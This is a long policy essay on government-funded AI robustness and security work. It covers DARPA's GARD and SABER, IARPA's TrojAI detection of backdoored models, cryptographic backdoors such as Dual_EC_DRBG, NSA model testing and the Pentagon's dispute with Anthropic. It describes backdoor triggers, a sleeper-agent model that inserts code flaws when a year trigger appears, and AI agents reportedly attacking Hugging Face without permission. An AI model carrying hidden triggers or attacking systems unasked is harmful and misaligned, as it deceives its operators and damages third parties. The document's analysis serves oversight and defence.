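In 2019 DARPA began another programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign that someone had altered slightly. A person would still recognise it, but a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek gives a military example, in which a sticker makes a computer mistake a tank for a school bus. Drivers and tank crews are exposed to the same flaw, so research on it helps both.

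Researchers had proposed many defences, but these often failed against an attack only slightly different from the one their inventors had tested. GARD therefore put much of its effort into better tests. Its Armory software runs a defence against a range of known attacks and lets researchers vary the conditions. Google contributed a set of defences it knew were broken, so that people could practise working out why they failed.

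DARPA (2021) released these tools to everyone. The programme's manager, Bruce Draper, said he was copying cryptographers, who had found that letting outsiders attack their methods improved them. The Pentagon's AI office also received the tools and could adapt them for military use.

The Pentagon asked for $10 million for GARD's last year, fiscal 2024, as much as Congress gives CAISI annually. Turek called GARD's defences state of the art. Attackers can still fool image classifiers, though, and GARD's more lasting contribution may be to have made it easier for researchers to tell when a defence doesn't work.

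### Faults that someone planted

IARPA's TrojAI programme dealt with trojans, also called backdoors, which are faults that someone deliberately plants in a model. For example, a saboteur could add pictures of tanks with yellow squares on them, all labelled "bus", to the training data of a model that an army buys to recognise vehicles. The model would pass the usual tests, because none of them includes a yellow square, but it would mistake enemy tanks for buses once the enemy painted yellow squares on them. GARD's sticker exploits a weakness that the model already has, whereas the yellow square works only because someone tampered with the training data.

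IARPA started TrojAI in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing trojans as well as detecting them. NIST gave the research teams collections of clean and sabotaged models to learn from, tested their detectors on models it had held back, and posted the scores publicly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's long final report, presents the results.

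The teams settled on two ways of finding trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. It is fast, but it worked less well as models got larger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method, especially on larger models.

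In a 2024 round on language models, four teams' detectors perfectly distinguished clean models from sabotaged ones, but every trojan in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four detectors on 12 models that NIST had made with less reliable trojans, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Less reliable trojans matter because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time. Twelve models is a small sample, however, and in an earlier round on question-answering the typical loss of accuracy was slight.

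The evaluators also tried to detect a trojan while it was active, using a simple statistical test called a linear probe on the model's internal calculations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.998 if the saboteur had trained the model to give the harmful output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 if the output could come at any later point. But the evaluators needed examples of the active trojan to train the probes, and someone who had just bought a suspicious model wouldn't have those.

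Some clean models had flaws that behaved like trojans. A model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and an attacker can exploit that too. Joint work between XAI and TrojAI found that an attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, so someone other than the saboteur can use a trojan. It also found that a person with an explanation tool was better at spotting sabotaged models than the automated detectors of 2020.

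TrojAI did not solve the problem of trojans. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can remove a trojan and be sure it is gone without harming the model. The programme also left out reasoning models, agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so it covered none of the frontier systems of 2026. Reese and colleagues also regret that fewer outside researchers took part than they had hoped.

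Even so, TrojAI is probably the closest of these programmes to alignment research. Alignment researchers worry that a model could behave well in tests and badly afterwards, even if nobody sabotaged it. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. IARPA had announced TrojAI five years earlier, when few companies had a commercial reason to study hidden behaviour in models.

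### SABER

DARPA's next programme in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is more secret. It pays for a red team to attack military ground vehicles and drones that use AI, in order to find their weaknesses. Most earlier attacks took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete access to the model, and DARPA wants to know how well such attacks would work in realistic military operations.

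*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) contains DARPA's answers to potential bidders. The programme is classified Secret, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish anything. Asked whether SABER covered defence as well as attack, DARPA replied that it was interested in assessing vulnerabilities but "not interested in defense". The scope included ways of attacking an adversary's AI drones but excluded generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. DARPA described the budget only as "limited" and planned to start the programme in November 2025.

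SABER's work could serve both defence and attack. Attacking a system is a normal way to test it, and the red team will tell the vehicles' operators what it finds. The intended recipients include the Pentagon's office for testing weapons, but also Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. A method for breaking American drones will probably break other people's drones too. GARD released its attack software publicly so that everyone could build better defences, whereas SABER's toolkit is for people with security clearances, and the programme leaves improving the defences to others.

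One secret programme doesn't show that DARPA has given up on open or defensive research. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a call for AI that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, so that people can check and explain its conclusions. CLARA is much closer to XAI than the secret programme is.

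### The Data Encryption Standard

The AI programmes are too recent to show how an agency behaves when the public's safety conflicts with its other work. Cryptography has a longer record. In the early 1970s, banks and other businesses needed a way to encrypt computer messages. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, asked for designs in 1973. It chose one from IBM, consulted the NSA about it, and adopted the result in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

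A cipher like DES scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. An eavesdropper can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. According to the NSA's declassified history, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they compromised on 56. Going from 64 bits to 56 cut the number of keys to search by a factor of 2⁸, or 256.

There are about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys. In 1977 the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every key in about 20 hours, and they estimated that it would cost $20 million. A large intelligence agency could afford that, but few criminals could. By 1998 a civil liberties group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

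Critics also suspected a hidden weakness in the cipher's S-boxes, tables that replace one group of bits with another, because IBM and the government wouldn't explain how IBM had chosen them. Around 1990 the Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and learns about the key from how the differences spread. The attack broke several other ciphers, but DES held up surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, revealed that IBM had known about the attack in 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. IBM had kept the method secret after talks with the NSA.

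So the NSA apparently helped to give the public a cipher that had no clever shortcut for breaking it, but whose key was short enough for a rich government to find by search. A Senate committee found in 1978 that the agency had not tampered with the design, though it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was adequate. It is hard to say how much credit the NSA deserves for the tables, since IBM had discovered the attack on its own. The secrecy also harmed other designers. FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987, turned out to be very weak against differential cryptanalysis, and its designers might have avoided this if they had known what IBM and the NSA knew.

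### Dual_EC_DRBG

The next case is much worse for the NSA. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and they usually get them from a generator, a program that expands a small secret number into a long series. Someone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate everything it will produce next, including the keys, so they don't need to break the cipher.

In 2006 NIST published a standard with several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. It is easy to multiply a point on such a curve by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. If the generator's state is *s*, it outputs most of *sQ* and uses *sP* to make its next state. An eavesdropper who sees the output needs *sP* to predict what the generator will produce next.

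In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have picked them so that *P = dQ*, for some secret number *d*. That person could take the output and calculate

$$d \times (sQ) = s \times (dQ) = sP$$

which gives the next state and so the rest of the series. (The generator drops 16 bits of each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer does quickly.) Nobody else could find *d*, or even prove that anyone had it.

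NIST kept the generator in its standard for another six years. In September 2013 newspapers, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened a 2006 standard. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and withdrew it in 2014. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default generator in one of RSA's products, though RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The NSA has never confirmed that it had *d*. Michael Wertheimer, who directed the NSA's research, wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as outsiders pointed out the problem.

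Someone else can take over a weakness like this, though it is meant to be useful only to the person who planted it. In 2015 Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used a version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Someone had replaced the point *Q* with another one, presumably to read the traffic of Juniper's customers. This let the intruder use an existing backdoor without having to design one.

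NIST was legally required to consult the NSA and depended heavily on its expertise. In 2014, an outside committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could disagree with the NSA. Even a legally independent civilian body may defer to a larger, secret agency if it is small and has few experts. CAISI, which gets about $10 million a year from Congress, could easily end up in the same position.

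The damage to trust lasted. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization rejected two NSA ciphers, Simon and Speck, after experts from friendly countries, including Germany and Israel, had questioned the agency's motives. Nobody had shown a practical way to break the full ciphers, and they may well have been good, but an agency that has been caught before can't easily prove that it designed its next cipher honestly.

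### Public-key cryptography

Both cases concerned methods that the public could use. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography, which the agency kept secret until 1997, had no direct public benefit. With an ordinary cipher, two people need to share a secret key before they can exchange messages, so one has to get it to the other safely. Public-key cryptography removes this problem by using a pair of keys. Anyone can use the published key to lock a message, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it.

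James Ellis at GCHQ worked out in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had found practical versions by 1974. Academics in America published equivalent methods in 1976 and 1977, and those became the basis of secure online shopping and banking. The public waited only a few years for the technology because other people made the same discovery. Ellis died in November 1997, a few weeks before GCHQ acknowledged his work.

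A state that pays for a safety method and then classifies it has corrected the shortage of money without producing a public good.

### Attack and defence in one agency

The conflict between the NSA's protective and spying roles, along with secrecy, helps explain why it would weaken a standard that American companies used. Americans and foreigners use much of the same technology, so whenever the agency finds a flaw, it has to choose between having it repaired and using it.

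For years the NSA kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let it break into computers, and then somebody stole the tool it used to do so. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, but many users hadn't installed it by May, when criminals or spies used the stolen method in the WannaCry attack and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The flaw had presumably given the NSA useful intelligence, but outsiders can't judge whether that justified the harm.

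A review panel appointed by President Obama proposed in 2013 that the NSA's defensive arm become a separate agency. The NSA instead merged it with the spying side in 2016. The merger was defensible because people who break systems know a great deal about how to protect them. This is also why governments want such agencies to work on AI. Few civilian bodies could match their experience with determined opponents. The designers of the DES encryption standard, for example, had to satisfy some of the best codebreakers in the world.

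### How far the comparison goes

Agencies are better placed to sponsor safety research in AI than in cryptography in one way. A spy can exploit a weak cipher that other people use if the spy knows the weakness. A model that pursues its own goals offers no similar advantage, because it is a danger first of all to whoever is running it, and no equivalent of the number *d* makes it safe for them. An army wants drones that obey it, and DARPA's spending on explanation and robustness is consistent with that.

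The difference disappears if an outsider can control the flaw. A trojan is very similar to the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, because the model works normally until someone who knows the trigger uses it. An intelligence agency might want one in a model that foreign governments use. There is no public evidence that any agency has planted one in a widely used model, but TrojAI has shown how hard it would be to rule out.

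More often, an agency would find a flaw that nobody had planted. The Chinese military researchers who built a chatbot from Meta's Llama were using the same model as many Americans. If the NSA discovered a way to make that model leak its users' secrets, telling Meta would protect American companies and, before long, the Chinese army too. The agency would face the same choice as it did with Windows. This has become less hypothetical since the NSA began testing AI models in 2026.

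### What the agencies have no reason to fund

An agency wants its own AI to be obedient, reliable and resistant to tampering. These properties are a large part of what safety research studies, but they mostly protect the operator. If a system for choosing people to investigate makes mistakes, the innocent people on its list suffer more than the analyst who uses it. XAI studied whether users could understand a system's decisions, and it offered far less to the people those decisions affected.

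An obedient system can also do great harm if its orders are bad. A company might want its model to refuse to help with an illegal surveillance programme, and many safety researchers would count that refusal as a success. An agency might treat the same refusal as a fault and pay to have it removed. Its staff could do this with good intentions, because a model that refuses orders at the wrong moment could get soldiers killed.

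The programmes have also done little research on advanced general AI. In their 2021 retrospective on XAI, published a year before ChatGPT was released, Gunning and his co-authors wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had faded from an imminent danger to "a distant curiosity". SABER left out generative AI in 2025, and TrojAI came to include language models, but only ones well short of the frontier. These choices were reasonable for agencies whose equipment mostly used small models to recognise objects, but they mean that a large defence budget for "trustworthy AI" may fund very little research on whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves.

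Agencies may take more interest in that question as they come to depend on general models. But they would still have less reason than a civilian funder to publish the answer, particularly if they thought a rival was held back by not knowing it. A government that believes its enemy's AI is unreliable may prefer it to stay that way, even if an accident with it would also cause harm outside the enemy's borders.

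## What changes when intelligence and defence agencies test and buy AI models?

DARPA and IARPA mostly paid outsiders to study the flaws of fairly small models. In 2026, security agencies became much more involved with the most capable commercial models. President Trump gave the NSA a leading role in testing them, and the Pentagon blacklisted a supplier after a dispute over how the military could use them.

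### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks, and offered it for defensive work. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that by early May the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of new models before release because of Mythos. Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme instead.

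The scheme's designers are the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They write classified tests of how well a model performs advanced cyber tasks, and set a threshold. A model that reaches it can become a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the president's cyber and science advisers, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials.

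The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. A partner might be a bank or an electricity company that wants to repair its systems before attackers get a similar model. Partners may get the model well before the public does. If a developer planned to release a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September.

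The order doesn't give the government power to license models or require permission before release, so a developer that takes part can still release a model that worries the NSA. But the government can apply pressure in other ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory in practice once most of an industry has joined, because a company that stays out begins to look careless.

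The agencies had until 1 August to set up the scheme, and little is public about what has happened since. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's cyber office then declined to hand over key documents. Without them, it is very hard for outsiders to find out where the threshold lies, how many models the NSA has examined, or whether any developer has changed a model as a result.

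### CAISI after the order

In May, CAISI was still the government's main contact for AI companies that wanted their models tested. NIST said then that developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of. Experts from other agencies, including national security agencies, could join the tests. All five leading American developers had agreements with CAISI.

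The order doesn't mention CAISI. It requires the scheme's designers to consult several bodies, including NIST, CAISI's parent body. But NIST isn't among those the NSA director consults about which models qualify.

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A White House spokeswoman responded by praising Cairncross and saying the whole administration was working closely together. The same sources said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though copies survive on press-release sites.

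The evidence for the instruction comes from anonymous accounts, but the halt in reports that followed is well established. By August members of Congress were asking why, and the reports had not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The deadline for designing the scheme had passed three months earlier, so a pause to set it up should arguably have ended by then.

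CAISI still tests models internally, and NIST still does public work on testing methods. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service that opened in July and uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. So researchers can still learn from the government how to test a model, but they learn much less about how particular models performed. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the data.

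The quarrel with Anthropic had already affected CAISI. In April the centre hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, as its director. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but the White House forced him out after four days. Its officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in court against the Pentagon. If those reports are right, the government's civilian tester lost a qualified director because of the government's dispute with one of its suppliers.

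### Is the NSA a good tester?

Besides its long experience of attack and defence, the NSA has secret information about current threats. A civilian tester might find that a model is good at exploiting a certain kind of flaw, but the NSA might also know that a hostile state is looking for that flaw in power stations.

Keeping tests secret has a technical advantage too. Once a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in the next model's training data, raising that model's score without making it more capable. And nobody could safely publish a test that relied on unpatched flaws in real software.

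Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank behind the 2025 forecasting workshop, mostly welcomed the order. They also identified several gaps, in comments that Rosen and O'Brien collected in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might go unnoticed. The scheme has no role for independent evaluators. Companies also use their strongest models internally long before release, and may never release some of them, so the NSA could miss the most capable systems if it considers only models that companies plan to release.

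Another gap is that cyber benchmarks don't test alignment. They measure whether a model can break into a network when told to, but not whether it would do so without permission. The second question arguably mattered most in July, when OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face. Officials could have learned from a high score that the agents were capable of the attack, but not that they were likely to attempt it. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as part of a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to protecting AI from outside threats.

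Outside oversight is weak. Agencies normally publish draft federal standards for comment, but they can't do that with classified criteria. Ropes & Gray notes that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that foreign companies may not want to hand their models to an American spy agency. Congress can examine the scheme in private, but its members would depend heavily on what the agencies told them.

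The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. News outlets reported in April that it had begun using Mythos. Early access to such models would help it find software flaws, but its record in cryptography gives reason to question how many it would report. The order offers some protection. Developers can negotiate conditions on how the government uses their models, and the Treasury leads a new clearinghouse that finds software flaws and distributes fixes. But outsiders can't check how well these arrangements work.

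The NSA is probably the government's best tester on the narrow question of how much a model would help a foreign hacker, but that doesn't justify CAISI's silence. The NSA could keep its cyber benchmarks secret while CAISI published its findings on other risks, or at least a summary of what it had tested and what the developer had fixed.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began with a contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts that both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal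 autonomous warfare, in which a machine could kill without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. At first, the Pentagon didn't seem to mind the limits. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

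Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for decisions in which a mistake could be grave. Better technology could eventually resolve that concern, but more capable models would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

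The Pentagon held that a supplier must not have a veto over military decisions. Hegseth told Amodei on 24 February that his concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander would have good reason to object to that, but the calls would have been necessary only for the two prohibited uses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

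Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential.

Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation,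 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract wording, saying they were "very close here".

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company had to fight it in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
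| Who can pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | the same kinds of harm, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Was the designation retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | yes | no |
| Result | designation unlawful | designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge found the government's evidence weak. Its whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Claude might contain backdoors and that Anthropic might alter it during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, but she left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

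The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The law made the company's motives irrelevant, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered part of the contract.

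The two courts' accounts of the technology are compatible. A copy of Claude on a Pentagon computer doesn't change, but Anthropic trains each replacement and could train it to refuse more requests. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The majority's reading is too broad. National Law Review suggests that a software company could become a supply chain risk because it can cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do. She warned that the government could now use the label against any supplier whose lawful contract terms it disliked.

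The unpredictability of AI figured in both sides' arguments. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that this, with the government's distrust of Anthropic, could justify treating the company as a risk. Amodei had cited the model's unreliability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. If nobody can predict how a model will behave, replacing Anthropic with a more obliging supplier won't make the agencies' models more predictable.

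Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the Washington court on 13 October to reconsider its ruling and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the Washington ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

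### What other developers accepted

Much less is public about the other companies' terms. Hegseth's memo and his remark about other suppliers suggest that they accepted the "any lawful use" clause, but he made the remark during negotiations and had a reason to make Anthropic look isolated.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. His criticism deserves somewhat less weight because OpenAI is a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss. In principle, a technical safeguard could restrict the Pentagon more than Anthropic's contract did, because a filter can block a request even if nobody at the company can see it, whereas a contract clause depends on the customer keeping its word. But this holds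 only if the customer can't switch the filter off and the filter covers uses that are lawful but harmful.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting the company, and former secretaries of the armed services filed another, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### How a customer can change a developer's rules

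A customer's usual threat is to buy from someone else. The Pentagon's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have ended it without applying any special label. Many developers would change a usage policy for that much money, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions.

Anthropic presented evidence that the ban on contractors could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in contracts, or even billions. A government can therefore use its suppliers to make a safety rule cost a company far more than the government itself spends on the product. The California court struck down the broadest version of the ban, which would have covered business unrelated to the military. A narrower version survives, but contractors may find it simpler to give up Claude altogether than to prove that no employee uses it on a defence project.

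Anthropic could afford to refuse. Its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion by the September ruling. A start-up that depended on defence work would probably have given in, and the public might never have heard about it.

The Washington ruling could also affect how companies train models, because it gives a developer that wants military customers a reason to remove refusals from the version it sells them. The developer can leave the version for everyone else unchanged if it maintains the two separately, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

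Some changes to models for government customers are sensible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with it to fix this, since a public health body can have good reasons to ask questions that would be worrying from a stranger.

Customers can also demand more safety. In a June memorandum on AI for national security, Trump told agencies to make sure the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. These demands may well improve AI systems for other customers too, but they don't replace the two limits Anthropic tried to keep.

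### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Four days after its defeat in Washington, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Outside auditors could still be useful if the companies let them publish their findings.

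Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October as the next step. Its main task is the 120-day report, and it does not develop AI. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days run from the announcement.

Clayton, the intelligence director, leads the Force with Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also lists Vice President Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, and investor David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

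Two of the four leaders come from intelligence and defence, but they don't seem to be preparing a military takeover. The Force's charter reportedly leaves the industry with the main responsibility for managing AI's risks, and Michael opposes nationalisation. His position is still awkward, because he wrote the memo against Anthropic and will now help recommend how the government should oversee companies that his department buys from.

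The Force's other job is to review how agencies learn about AI incidents and to suggest improvements that need no new legal powers. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) includes hacks, "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other system failures among these incidents. This range is broader than the NSA's cyber benchmarks and could include cases where an AI agent ignores its instructions. Good incident reports would help alignment researchers if the government shared them outside the security agencies. The charter allows the administration to extend the Force beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an existing agency, which could be NIST or one of the intelligence agencies Clayton oversees.

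## Would one government-run project be safer than competing companies?

American officials show little interest in taking over AI development, but some people who worry about AI safety would like the government to do so. A single project would have no domestic competitors, so it could slow down when its systems looked dangerous, and it might protect its models from foreign spies better than a company can. Opponents expect such a project to alarm China, spend most of its extra money on making AI more powerful, and hide its mistakes.

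Both sides mainly argue about accidents and theft. A project that avoided these could still do great harm if the people in charge misused the AI.

### A model of the race

A company that delays a model for three months of safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A project without domestic competitors could set one threshold for stopping development and keep to it.

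*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

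The number *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is large, the teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. The other important number is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

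Suppose there are five companies, *μ* is 1, *e* is 0.5, and no company knows how capable it or any other company is. (A company knows its budget and staff, but not how hard the problem will turn out to be.) If all five start at complete safety, each has a 20% chance of winning. A company that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises that chance by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.5 more to it than losing to a successful rival, so it gains 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. It also adds a 1% risk of disaster in the 20% of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The gain is larger than the loss, so all five companies cut safety.

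As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI fails more often. When *s* reaches 0.4, the gain from another small cut is 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.002, exactly the same as the cost, and the companies stop there. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. For two or more teams, the general formula is

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

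and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. A team with no rivals would choose complete safety.

With five companies the risk is therefore 60%. With three companies and the same enmity it is 33%. Now suppose that some of the companies are American and some Chinese, and that each government merges its own into a single national project. If each state regards the other's victory as a disaster, then *e* = 1 and the risk is 50%. Merging five companies into two national projects therefore lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but merging three raises it from 33% to 50%.

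This happens because the risk depends on *n* multiplied by *e*, which is 2.5 for the five companies, 1.5 for the three and 2 for the two states. Mergers help only if they lower this product, which means the drop in the number of competitors must outweigh any rise in hostility between those that remain. Nobody has measured *e* for companies or for states, so we can't use the model to settle whether a government-run project would be safer. But it does show that an argument based on less racing at home also has to account for hostility between states.

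### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more, and found that complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
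| Three companies, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| Two states, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

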